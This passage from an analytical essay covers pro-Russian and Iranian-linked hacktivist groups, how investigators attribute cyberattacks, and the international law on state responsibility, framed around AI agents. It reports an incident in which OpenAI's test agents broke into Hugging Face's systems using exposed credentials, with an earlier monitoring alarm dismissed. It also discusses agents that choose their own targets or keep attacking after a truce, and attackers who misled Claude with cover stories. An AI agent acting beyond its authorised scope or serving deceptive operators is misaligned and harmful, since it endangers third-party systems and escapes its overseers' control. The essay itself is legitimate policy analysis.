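The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) appeared in March 2022 and looked like the IT Army's counterpart. Its volunteers downloaded a program called DDoSia, which attacked whatever targets the leaders chose. According to the US Justice Department, the group published a daily leaderboard of its most active volunteers and paid the top ones in cryptocurrency. CSIS's *How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian Cybercrime* estimates it had 4,000 volunteers. They attacked Swedish banks and authorities, more than 250 German companies and institutions, and organisations linked to the NATO summit of June 2025. The payments and the leaderboard may explain why NoName kept going, while most of the defacers in the Cambridge study lost interest within weeks.

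European governments treated the pro-Russian hacktivist network as a matter for the police. In Operation Eastwood, which Europol and Eurojust coordinated, police disrupted more than 100 computer systems, searched 24 homes and questioned 13 people between 14 and 17 July 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pro-Russian Cybercrime Network Demolished in Operation Eastwood*. They made two arrests, in France and Spain. Eurojust's *Hacktivist group responsible for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in Europe taken down* (2025) reports seven arrest warrants, some for the main instigators. Computing's *Europol cripples pro-Russia cybercrime network* says the authorities warned more than 1,000 people linked to the network that they could be legally liable.

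As CSIS expected, the success was temporary. By June 2026 NoName was running "Patriotic Online Games" with cryptocurrency rewards for attacks on Europe, as Fadilpašić reports in *Russian hackers attack Europe for the Motherland* (2026). In autumn 2026 the group boasted of breaking into a Czech boiler house, but Novinky.cz's *Proruští hackeři chtějí ztrestat Česko za podporu Ukrajiny* notes that the group did not say where the boiler house was or whether the heating had failed.

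*Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, a December 2025 joint advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA and several partners, gives a different account of who ran the group. It concludes that NoName began as a covert project of CISM, a body set up on the Kremlin's behalf that supposedly monitored the internet for the safety of young Russians. According to the advisory, CISM staff developed DDoSia, paid for the servers and picked the targets that volunteers attacked.

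The advisory gives a similar account of a more dangerous group, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn, or CARR. A unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, probably helped create CARR in early 2022 and probably paid for its DDoS tools until at least September 2024. The Justice Department goes further and alleges that the GRU founded, funded and directed the group. Someone using an online name linked to at least one GRU officer told CARR's leaders what kinds of victims to attack. At times CARR had more than 100 members, some of them minors.

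The Justice Department says CARR tampered with the controls of public water systems in several American states, spilling hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water. It also blames CARR for an attack on a Los Angeles meat plant in November 2024 that spoiled thousands of pounds of meat and caused an ammonia leak. The attackers were not especially skilled. According to the advisory, they searched the internet for control screens with weak passwords or none, changed settings, and filmed the results. They often misunderstood the machinery and sometimes misidentified the victim. By December 2025 nobody had been injured.

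It is unclear whether the GRU was behind the meat plant attack. The Justice Department treats CARR and a group called Z-Pentest as the same organisation. The advisory, published at the same time, says that CARR's administrators fell out with the GRU over money and support, and set up Z-Pentest without it in September 2024. If so, the attack came about two months after at least some of the hackers had left their sponsor. The Justice Department and the advisory don't agree on how far the GRU's control extended, even though American investigators had years to study the group and had a suspect in court.

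The United States responded with restraint when foreign hackers damaged its water supply. It sanctioned two members of CARR in July 2024 and later offered rewards of up to $10 million for information on NoName and up to $2 million for information on CARR. It also charged a Ukrainian woman, Victoria Dubranova, with helping both groups. She pleaded not guilty, and her trials were due to begin in February and April 2026.

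Europe has relied on sanctions too. In July 2026 the EU and Britain jointly sanctioned Russians over cyberattacks and accused the FSB, Russia's security service, of coordinating state and non-state attackers, according to Kyiv Independent's *EU, UK impose first-ever joint sanctions against Russian cyber-war complex* (2026). The EU sanctioned NoName itself in November. Punto Informatico's *NoName057(16)* describes the resulting asset freezes and travel bans as unlikely to stop the group.

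These two groups did change what states did, but the responses they prompted were mild. They may also have made states less likely to believe that a private individual acted alone. Suppose A's government tells D that the agent at the port belonged to a private importer acting alone. D's analysts will remember that Russian hackers who presented themselves as patriotic volunteers allegedly had an intelligence service behind them, and they won't be able to tell from A's denial alone whether it is true.

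### The wars of 2025 and 2026

The clash between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was closer to the port scenario because it was a fast-moving crisis between two nuclear powers. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire on 10 May. Hacktivists on both sides, and sympathisers in other countries, announced many attacks. Cybercrime police in the Indian state of Maharashtra counted about 1.5 million attempts and said only about 150 had succeeded. Neither government publicly gave hacktivism as a reason for a military strike, and website defacements were minor compared with the missiles and drones already crossing the border.

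Israel and Iran fought for twelve days that June. Predatory Sparrow, a group that presents itself as hacktivists and that many experts link to Israel, said it had destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. It then took about $90 million from an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange and sent it to addresses where nobody could recover it. Iran's government cited cyberattacks on banks and the exchange when it cut most of its own people off from the global internet.

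In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, a self-described hacktivist group called Handala attacked the American medical technology company Stryker and wiped many of its devices. The Justice Department linked the group to Iran's intelligence ministry and seized its websites. As with CARR, the damage was serious, the attackers were probably not volunteers, and the direct response came from law enforcement. Because the war was already under way, it is hard to know what effect the same attack would have had in peacetime.

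Hackers also claim attacks that they may not have carried out. In autumn 2026 someone attacked the freezers of European supermarkets, and NoName and Z-Pentest claimed responsibility. *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?* (Shakirov, 2026) shows that they gave no evidence and made the claim only after somebody else had suggested that they were responsible. Punto Informatico reports that several security experts suspect Iranians. According to *Pro-Russian hackers declare ‘cyberwar’ on Norway* (Krivtsova, 2026), another pro-Russian group, Server Killers, declared "cyberwar" on Norway in August and claimed a large DDoS attack on its government services. If an agent broke the port's booking system by accident, a group like this might well claim to have done it on purpose.

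### Rules for civilian hackers

The International Committee of the Red Cross worried about all this enough to publish guidance in October 2023. ICRC (2023) noted that some groups had thousands of hackers in their channels and gave members automated tools, and that some had reportedly attacked hospital websites. It set out eight rules, based on the laws of war:

1. Do not direct cyberattacks against civilian objects.
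2. Do not use malware or other tools that spread automatically and damage military and civilian objects indiscriminately.
3. When planning an attack on a military target, do everything feasible to avoid or minimise harm to civilians.
4. Do not conduct any cyber operation against medical or humanitarian facilities.
5. Do not attack anything that the population needs to survive, or that could release dangerous forces.
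6. Do not threaten violence to spread terror among civilians.
7. Do not incite others to break the laws of war.
8. Follow these rules even if the enemy does not.

The IT Army promised to "make best efforts to follow the rules" even if that put it at a disadvantage, according to the encyclopaedia article *International Committee of the Red Cross rules of engagement for civilian hackers*. The IT Army also said it already ruled out attacks on healthcare. The leader of Killnet, a pro-Russian group, first asked the BBC why he should listen to the Red Cross, but within days he said he would comply.

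The groups gave up little by making these promises. On a plain reading, the first rule forbids attacks on pharmacies, shops and food delivery services, all of which the IT Army had attacked in 2022. CARR's intrusions into water systems continued a pattern that the fifth rule was meant to prevent. The rules also apply only to armed conflict, so they would not cover an agent that shut down a port during a peacetime crisis.

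AI agents make some of the rules for civilian hackers harder to follow. ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025) says that civilians who conduct cyber operations in a war must learn, understand and respect what the law allows. According to The Record's *Red Cross releases ethical guidelines for hacktivists in war*, the Red Cross also tells hackers to stop an attack in some circumstances. Someone whose agent picks its own targets overnight can't respect the law or stop an attack unless the agent does it for them.

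### What agents change

The best-supported change is that AI agents can make volunteers more skilled. Most volunteers could do little more than flood or deface a website. The lone French-speaking hacktivist did far more with Claude, and Anthropic's records of banned accounts also support this. There is no comparable evidence for attacks on industrial equipment. CARR's members did not understand the plants they tampered with, and an agent could explain the machinery to them. That would probably make deliberate damage worse, though it might also prevent some accidental damage.

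Agents might also keep a campaign going after its supporters lose interest. The IT Army's history gives some reason to doubt this, because its volunteers already had programs that fetched targets and attacked without supervision, and participation still seems to have declined. Somebody has to pay for the server and want the attack to continue. But those programs needed people to supply new addresses and methods, whereas an agent can look for another way in when the first one fails. It is reasonable to infer that volunteer campaigns would last longer with agents, but nobody has measured it.

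The number of people involved will matter less, because an agent lets a committed person do more. Even among defacers, ten people caused more than half of the attacks on Russian sites after the invasion. We can only guess whether thousands of people would use agents for attacks, and most users of personal agents have no wish to attack anyone. Providers can also close users' accounts, a power no ministry had over the IT Army, but they can't do this to someone running an open-weight model at home.

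Agents could make the choice of targets less predictable. NoName's leaders chose targets centrally. The IT Army published its target lists, which left volunteers some room to argue. When some wanted to attack the payment company QIWI, one objected that people needed a way to send money from Russia to Ukraine. A person who tells an agent to "hurt D's economy" may never learn which targets it picked. No public case shows a volunteer's agent choosing its own targets in a war, so this risk is an inference from the accidents at AISI and OpenAI. The attacks might resemble those of CARR, whose members attacked whatever was easy to reach and could not predict the damage.

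A ceasefire may be the hardest problem. Maharashtra's police said that attacks on India fell after the truce of May 2025 but did not stop, so even human volunteers are hard to call off. A program that takes its targets from a central list should at least stop when the organisers empty the list. A private person's agent has no such list. It might read the news and stop if its deployer had told it to, or it might carry on because the deployer has forgotten about it. This is inference too, and the failures of OpenClaw's scheduler in early 2026 suggest that many agents would have stalled long before a truce. But if D's port failed on the second night of a truce, D might conclude that A was breaking the agreement, even though A's government could truthfully say that it had told its citizens to stop.

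## How do investigators work out who is behind an attack, and what do agents change?

If D's port failed on the second night of a truce, D's government would want to know within hours who was responsible. Investigators can often find out, but it may take them weeks or years. Most of their evidence points to a place or a group of people and does little to show whether a government gave the orders. The attacker's skill used to be one of the few clues that helped with that, but AI agents make it a weaker one. However, the company that serves an agent's model may hold better evidence than investigators used to get.

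The word "attribution" has several meanings. Technical attribution is a finding about which machines, tools and people carried out an operation. Political attribution is a government's decision to blame a state or group, publicly or privately. Legal attribution is a finding, under international law's own tests, that conduct counts as an act of a state.

### From traces to a culprit

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, analysts reconstruct how the intruders got in and what they did. At the operational level, they combine this with other information to work out what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have carried it out. At the strategic level, senior officials and analysts judge who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond. Certainty tends to fall at each higher level, because log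 files can show how an intruder entered a network but rarely why.

The technical evidence is of several kinds:

- Infrastructure: Attackers tend to reuse servers and web addresses, which links one operation to another. If they rented a server, the hosting company may have registration details and logs.
- Code: Researchers were reasonably certain that the authors of Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, also wrote the spying program Duqu, because the two shared components that few people had. Common tools reveal much less.
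- Working hours: In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. Their system checked for instructions during office hours in Shanghai and switched off for lunch, nights and weekends.
- Language: The authors of a spying program called Careto used Spanish slang that a foreigner would be unlikely to know.
- Targets: Card numbers attract criminals, while military plans attract intelligence agencies.
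- Mistakes: The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had used years earlier in a post that gave his real email address.

An attacker can easily fake working hours and language, so neither proves much alone.

Some of the most persuasive attributions rest on identifying a particular person. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, started with an intruder who used the nickname "cpyy". Registration records connected the nickname to a man called Chen Ping. Chen had an online photo album with a folder named "office", and its pictures of military hats and buildings led Hartley to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. The same method could help to clear A's government. If D's investigators identified the importer, her photographs would presumably show a warehouse rather than a military site.

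Governments can also draw on sources that companies lack. In 1998 American officials discovered that someone was stealing data from military, energy and space agency computers. The case overwhelmed the FBI at first. The Defense Department then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which might show whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. These sources helped officials tie the operation, known as Moonlight Maze, to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Few countries could do the same, and D might have to rely on an ally or a security company.

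In the port case, many of these clues fit a government and its citizens equally well. The importer speaks the same language as A's spies, lives in the same time zone and cares about the same port. Evidence of money, organisation, secret knowledge or contact with a known state unit could tell the two apart. Without it, analysts may rely on what they already believe, for instance that patriotic volunteers are usually a front for a government.

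Rid and Buchanan imagine a case in which the Saudi government discovers that local Shia activists attacked its oil company. Prejudiced investigators might assume that Iran had given the orders, even if the evidence implicated only the activists. Governments faced a similar problem in 1914, when they had to decide whether Gavrilo Princip, who had shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, was an agent of the Serbian state.

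### From a finding to an accusation

Analysts usually say how sure they are. In October 2020, Britain blamed the GRU for attacks on the Olympics, an assessment its National Cyber Security Centre made "with high confidence", according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*. A confidence level describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning and is not a percentage. A minister may mistake "high confidence" for certainty.

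Politicians decide what happens next. Rid and Buchanan argue that "attribution is what states make of it", since governments choose how much effort to put in and when the evidence is good enough to act on. Serious damage attracts investigators, while a break-in with no obvious effect may never get a proper inquiry. The port would get plenty of attention, but investigators might not have enough time, because political events can move faster than the investigation.

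Governments must also decide how much evidence to publish. Publishing evidence lets outsiders find mistakes, but it can also expose sources and methods. In October 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a destructive attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco, mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, and left the press to connect the two. The 2014 charges against the Chinese officers were far more detailed, though they included little forensic evidence. When the United States blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony that year, experts were sceptical until the FBI provided more evidence (Edwards, 2017).

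Investigators' overall record is better than many people assume. Egloff observes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have improved at attribution, often with help from companies, and that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity. But they can still get an urgent case wrong, and two older cases show how the evidence can mislead.

### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, somebody began breaking into unclassified American military computers. At the time, Iraq was obstructing weapons inspectors, and the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the region. The National Security Archive (2023) has published documents from the investigation, which the government called Solar Sunrise. Investigators found that the intruders had come through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few internet gateways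 into Iraq. The timing, targets and route all suggested that Iraq was responsible.

The intruders reached no classified systems, but they did get into logistics, administration and accounting systems that the military needed to deploy its forces. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, Hamre told President Clinton early on that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps fired by Iraq.

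On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California. An Israeli teenager known as "The Analyzer" had been guiding them.

Officials had never been sure that Iraq was responsible. In DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, Hamre says that after about a week they thought it was probably hackers, but an overseas element left them in doubt. The apparent skill of the operation also misled people. *FBI Eyes Teens in Pentagon 'Attacks'* (1998) quotes Bill Zane, who owned a Californian internet provider that the intruders seem to have used. Even after the boys became suspects, he said the volume and method of the activity set it apart from a hobbyist's, and he doubted that "a couple of teenagers did that", though the intruders turned out to be three teenagers.

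The United States is not known to have retaliated against Iraq over the break-ins, so this was a near miss. It helped that two of the hackers lived in California, where the FBI could go to their homes. D's police could not do that in A. The search also took more than three weeks, a long time when ships are waiting offshore.

### The planted clues in Olympic Destroyer

A false flag is evidence that an attacker plants to make an operation look like someone else's. Nobody seems to have tried to frame Iraq in 1998. The best-documented false flag comes from the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea.

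On 9 February, around the opening ceremony, malware deleted system files on the organisers' computers. The Olympic website, display screens and public Wi-Fi failed, and some people could not print their tickets. The organisers restored everything within hours, but finding the culprit took longer. According to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, within days research teams found features in the malware that they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea.

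Most programs built with Microsoft's programming tools contain a hidden record of the tools used. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported on its research blog, Securelist, that the record in the malware's file-wiping component exactly matched one in a program by Lazarus, a North Korean group. This looked like especially strong evidence that the same people had built both.

Kaspersky's analysts then compared the record with the program it was supposed to describe. The record listed an old version of Microsoft's tools, but the program contained code that only the 2010 version produces. Somebody had copied the record from the Lazarus program. They also found another version of the component, apparently built in a hurry soon after the attack, with a genuine record.

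They had noticed the match on 13 February but did not blame Lazarus, because it seemed "too good to be true". In October 2020, two years and eight months after the attack, the United States charged six GRU officers over this and other operations, and Britain said the GRU had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. According to the law blog Alston Privacy, the American indictment also alleges that the attackers made their code look like the work of Lazarus. In the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, prosecutors thanked several technology companies, Britain's intelligence services, and the authorities of South Korea and New Zealand, among others.

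The forgery failed because experts were suspicious and had time to check. Officials in a hurry might have accepted the match. An agent that can write malware could presumably also copy another group's quirks, which would make this kind of deception possible for a private person.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested how well investigators can attribute an attack by an AI agent. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had got into part of its infrastructure. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days, and worked out which credentials the intruder had touched and which of its actions were decoys.

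From all this, Hugging Face learned a lot about what had happened but not who had done it. The company named no suspect. It did not know which model the agents used, or even whether it was a hosted model that someone had tricked or an open-weight one. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which did not know this either. The table combines the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) with the one in OpenAI's August technical report.

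| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into its systems | The agents are taking a test of their hacking skills |
| 16 | Announces the break-in | Asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI is affected too |
| 19 | | Detects suspicious activity on its own network and investigates |
| 20 | Replies that it has already revoked the credentials OpenAI is asking about | Asks for help revoking credentials its agents had found, and realises that it is the source of the attack |
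| 21 | | Tells the public that its models did it |

The victim, Hugging Face, and the culprit, OpenAI, were therefore in contact for four days before either understood what had happened. They made the connection when OpenAI's internal investigation found the credentials that Hugging Face had cancelled after the attack. Hugging Face could not have made that connection from its own records.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

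OpenAI (2026) said that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and had turned one into a relay. Tracing the traffic back might have led investigators to the wrong people, as with the requests that passed through the Portuguese web archive.

After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, joked on X that the company had suspected a frontier lab (a developer of the most advanced models) because the agent was so sophisticated. Open Forum's *Running amok*, by David Wroe and Justin Bassi of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the suspect as a "presumably Chinese" lab attacking on purpose. Wroe and Bassi added the nationality themselves, as the post they quote does not mention China.

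Delangue's company had judged the attacker by skill and correctly identified the kind of organisation behind the attack. It could not tell from skill which lab was responsible or that the attack was an accident. Wroe and Bassi's gloss did no harm because everyone already knew who was responsible. But officials in D could just as easily attach a nationality to an attacker before anyone knew who it was.

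OpenAI's account is credible partly because the company was admitting something embarrassing and partly because it asked outsiders to check some of the account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, although OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

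The outcome would depend on which model a private person's agent used. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised this activity as unsafe, so it might well have noticed an agent running on one of them sooner. If the agent ran on an open-weight model at home, there would be no second company to exchange information with.

### Does skill still point to a state?

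Otto (2026) explains in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that for decades, investigators took sophisticated operations as a sign of a state and crude ones as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic claims that skill is no longer a reliable sign, based on cases such as the French-speaking hacktivist, the ShinyHunters criminals and the Russian espionage group, who all ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that Google gave a similar warning that week.

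To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that states are behind 200 of every 1,000 attacks and show high skill in 80 per cent of them, which makes 160 skilled attacks. Private attackers are behind the other 800 and show high skill in only 2 per cent, which adds 16 more. A skilled attack then has a 91 per cent chance (160 in 176) of being a state's.

Now suppose that agents raise the share of private attacks that are skilled from 2 to 40 per cent. Private attackers then carry out 320 skilled attacks while states still carry out 160, so the chance that a state is behind a skilled attack falls to 160 in 480, or 33 per cent. An investigator who kept blaming states for every skilled attack would be wrong two times out of three.

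This is an application of Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (share of state attacks with the clue ÷ share of private attacks with the clue)

Before investigators consider the clue, the odds that a state is behind the attack are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. In the first case, the clue multiplies those odds by 40 (80 ÷ 2), which makes them 10 to 1 in favour of a state. In the second, it multiplies them by only 2 (80 ÷ 40), which makes them 2 to 1 against. To get back to 10 to 1, investigators would need other, independent evidence that is 20 times as common in state attacks as in private ones.

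When the clue is weak, investigators' conclusions depend more on what they believed at the start. If a crisis persuades D's officials that states are behind half of all incidents, they will put the chance that a state is behind a skilled attack at 67 per cent, even in the second case. That doubles their estimate, although they have learned nothing new about the attack.

Nobody knows the real percentages. Anthropic's report is good evidence that some private attackers now work at a level that used to require a team. But it covers only unusual cases involving Anthropic's own models, so it does not show how common these attackers are, and the true figure might be much closer to 2 per cent than to 40. Skill was never a perfect guide to who was behind an attack, as Zane's comment about the teenagers shows.

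Some operations still point strongly to a state. Stuxnet's makers needed hard-to-get details of Iran's centrifuges and had to test the program on machines of the same type, which an agent can't supply. Anthropic's claim is most convincing for ordinary break-ins and data theft, which depend on labour and widely available knowledge. The failure of the port's booking system is in that category.

Signs that a large organisation is behind an attack may also be becoming less reliable. Rid and Buchanan suggest that an intruder who repeatedly attacks a target it has already breached can be a big organisation with confused management. Agents can produce the same pattern. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents in separate tests repeated a method that another agent had already used successfully. OpenAI is a big organisation, but one person running many agents could produce this pattern too.

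Anthropic thinks that intent now distinguishes state attackers from private ones better than skill does. Intent is a good enough guide for the Russian group, which went after Ukrainian officials and drone makers, and for criminals who demand money. It is less useful to a victim who has to guess the intent from the target. Judged by their targets, the students in Changsha could be mistaken for spies, and the importer's agent could be mistaken for a state attacker because it did what A's government might have wanted.

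### What agents leave behind

Agents also create evidence that human hackers do not. They can generate a lot of detectable activity, too fast for a person to have typed. In the espionage campaign that it calls GTG-1002, Anthropic saw Claude make thousands of requests, at several operations a second. Claude also sometimes reported credentials that did not work, and an agent that tried to use them would leave a record of failed logins.

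Agents also have recognisable habits, which helped researchers link some of the hacking attempts of May and June to OpenAI. But such habits identify only a model or its developer, and a popular model may have millions of users in many countries. Some older clues also become weaker. Working hours reveal less about an attacker when an agent can work all night without a break, and common open-source tools reveal little about who is using them.

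The best new evidence is in the AI provider's account records, which the victim does not see. These records can include the instructions a person gave the agent, and can show when people stepped in. In GTG-1002, people stepped in for a few minutes at a time to approve the next stage of an attack.

In the GTG-1002 case, too, the provider kept most of its evidence to itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company discovered in mid-September 2025 that someone was using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

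The report does not explain why Anthropic thought the group was Chinese or worked for a state. It calls the operation well resourced and professionally coordinated, but Anthropic later argued that these are no longer reliable signs of state involvement. It also contains no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that others could look for in their own records.

A reader commenting on Schneier's post cited a critic, djnn, who wanted artefacts that defenders could use to detect the attack on their own networks. The reader wondered how useful these would be, since the attackers had relied mostly on open-source tools. That may be a fair answer for defenders, but outsiders who want to check the accusation against China still have to take Anthropic's word for it. Anthropic may well be right, and it may have good reasons to protect its sources and methods.

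The company disclosed more about the Russian group in 2026. It reported that one operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz", described the group's targets and malware, and published technical indicators. It also said its conclusion was consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name for hackers whom Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Another government could compare at least some of this with its own evidence.

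Account records can also mislead investigators. The operators behind GTG-1002 told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, so a user's instructions may contain a cover story. With stolen API keys, the trail may be even longer than in the hacktivist's case. Anthropic describes brokers selling stolen access to resellers, who sell it on, so there may be several strangers between the account holder and the person instructing the agent.

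Forwarded requests can also mislead investigators trying to identify a country. Otto reports that Anthropic has accused two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as their own. If the accusation is true, Anthropic's records of such a request would lead to a Chinese company, even if the customer was an importer in Brazil.

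Even if a provider had the right person's records, it would still need to convince D. Suppose C is an ally of A, and the company in C tells D that a private importer was responsible. D's officials would have reason to doubt the explanation and would want to see the records themselves.

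## When is a state legally responsible for a private person's agent?

Suppose D's officials see the records and accept that the importer deployed the agent. Under international law, the disruption at the port was fairly clearly not an act of state A, because a state is not responsible for everything its residents do. A would be responsible if the importer worked for its government and was acting in that role, if the government had ordered or controlled what she did, or if it later adopted her act as its own. These facts are usually hard to prove. The law is most uncertain when a government gave a vague order and the agent chose the target.

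Governments have sometimes acted before the question of legal responsibility was settled. In August 1923 unknown gunmen in Greece killed Enrico Tellini, an Italian general leading an international commission to mark out the border with Albania. Italy blamed Greece, and within days it shelled and occupied the Greek island of Corfu. The League of Nations put the legal question to a group of jurists. Greece had already paid Italy 50 million lire when the jurists answered, the next year, that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to catch the culprits.

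### The rule and its exceptions

The main text on state responsibility is a set of Articles by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them. But courts treat many of them as an accurate account of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

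Six of the Articles could make a state responsible for what somebody's agent did:

- Article 4: The conduct of a state's organs is the conduct of the state. A ministry, an army and a town council are all organs, and a junior official's acts count as much as a minister's.
- Article 5: A private body acts for the state when it uses governmental powers that the law has given it. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it arrests someone, but not when it sells tickets.
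- Article 7: The state stays responsible when an organ or an Article 5 body exceeds its authority or disobeys orders, as long as it was acting in its official capacity. In one old case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because they had used their position as officers.
- Article 8: Private people act for the state if they are in fact following its instructions, or are under its direction or control, when they do the thing in question.
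- Article 9: Private people act for the state if they do the work of government because the real authorities have collapsed or fled, for example during a revolution. This is rare, but it might cover volunteers who used agents to run a fallen ministry's computer defences.
- Article 11: A private act becomes the state's if the state acknowledges it and adopts it as its own.

The Articles do not mention software that makes decisions. The simplest way to apply them is to treat an agent as a tool, so that whatever it does counts as its deployer's conduct. Whether a state is responsible then depends on how the deployer was connected to its government.

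### What the courts have decided

International courts have disagreed about what "control" means in Article 8, a dispute that began before the Articles existed. In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, and won much of its case in 1986.

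In *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, usually known as *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held the United States responsible for mines in Nicaraguan ports because the people who laid them were paid by an American agency or acting on its instructions. The court did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses against civilians, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. Providing money, weapons, training and help with choosing targets and planning was not enough to make the United States responsible.

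In 1999 a different court, the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, had to decide in its case against Duško Tadić whether the war in Bosnia was international. That depended partly on whether Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb army. The appeal judges thought effective control was too strict a test for an organised force, and required only "overall control". Under this test, Belgrade had to help plan and supervise the army's operations as well as pay and equip it, but did not have to direct each operation.

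The ICJ returned to the question when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. Its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) recounts that Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men at Srebrenica in July 1995. Belgrade had given these forces considerable military and financial support and had paid some officers' salaries. The judges still did not consider the forces organs of the state. They also found that the forces lacked the "complete dependence" on Belgrade that would have made them organs in practice.

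The judges then applied the effective control test from *Nicaragua* and found that the massacre was not Serbia's act, although Serbia had failed in its own duty to prevent it. They accepted that the overall control test might help to decide whether a war is international, but thought it was too broad for deciding state responsibility.

Effective control is therefore the better-supported test, and it benefits governments that work through proxies. Even if the GRU funded CARR and steered its choice of victims, Russia might not be responsible for a particular break-in at a waterworks. The case against Russia would be much stronger for NoName's attacks if CISM picked the targets. But the strict test also helps preserve peace, because it gives an injured state fewer legal grounds to retaliate against a government that could not have stopped the attack.

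The choice of test matters little for a lone individual, because the judges in *Tadić* applied the overall control test only to organised groups with a chain of command. For someone acting alone, they required proof that the state had given specific instructions for the act or had publicly approved it afterwards. Someone who runs fifty agents would presumably still count as an individual under this rule.

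A state can also become responsible for a private act after the event. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. In 1980 the ICJ found no proof that they had seized it on Iran's behalf. Ayatollah Khomeini had called on students to step up their attacks on the United States, but the judges thought this too general to have authorised the seizure. His congratulations that evening did not make the seizure an act of Iran either. The occupation became an act of Iran once he announced that the militants would hold the embassy and the hostages to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities went along with this.

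These courts required strong evidence. For charges as grave as genocide, the ICJ required "fully conclusive" proof, including proof of who was responsible. It treated press reports only as support for other evidence. In *Nicaragua*, the judges examined a US allegation that Nicaragua was arming rebels in El Salvador. They inferred that some aid had come from Nicaraguan territory until early 1981, but found the evidence for later years very weak. Nicaragua's foreign minister had argued that a poor country could not seal hundreds of kilometres of jungle border, and A could make a similar argument about its internet connections.

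### The Tallinn Manual

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) applies these rules to cyber operations. Independent experts wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, and it does not bind states. Rule 15 combines Articles 4 and 5, so a state is responsible for the cyber operations of its organs and of bodies that exercise governmental authority. Rule 17 combines Articles 8 and 11, so a state is responsible for a private group's operation if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state acknowledges and adopts the operation. The experts preferred the effective control test to the overall control test.

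They were also cautious about technical evidence. Under the Manual, the fact that an attack came from government computers is "usually insufficient evidence for attributing the operation to that State", as Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. Somebody else may have taken over those computers. If D traced the port's trouble to a server in A's transport ministry, it would still need to find out who was using it.

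The centre started a five-year project in 2021 to produce a third edition. In October 2026, legal researchers writing about autonomous cyber operations were still using the 2017 edition.

### Five cases

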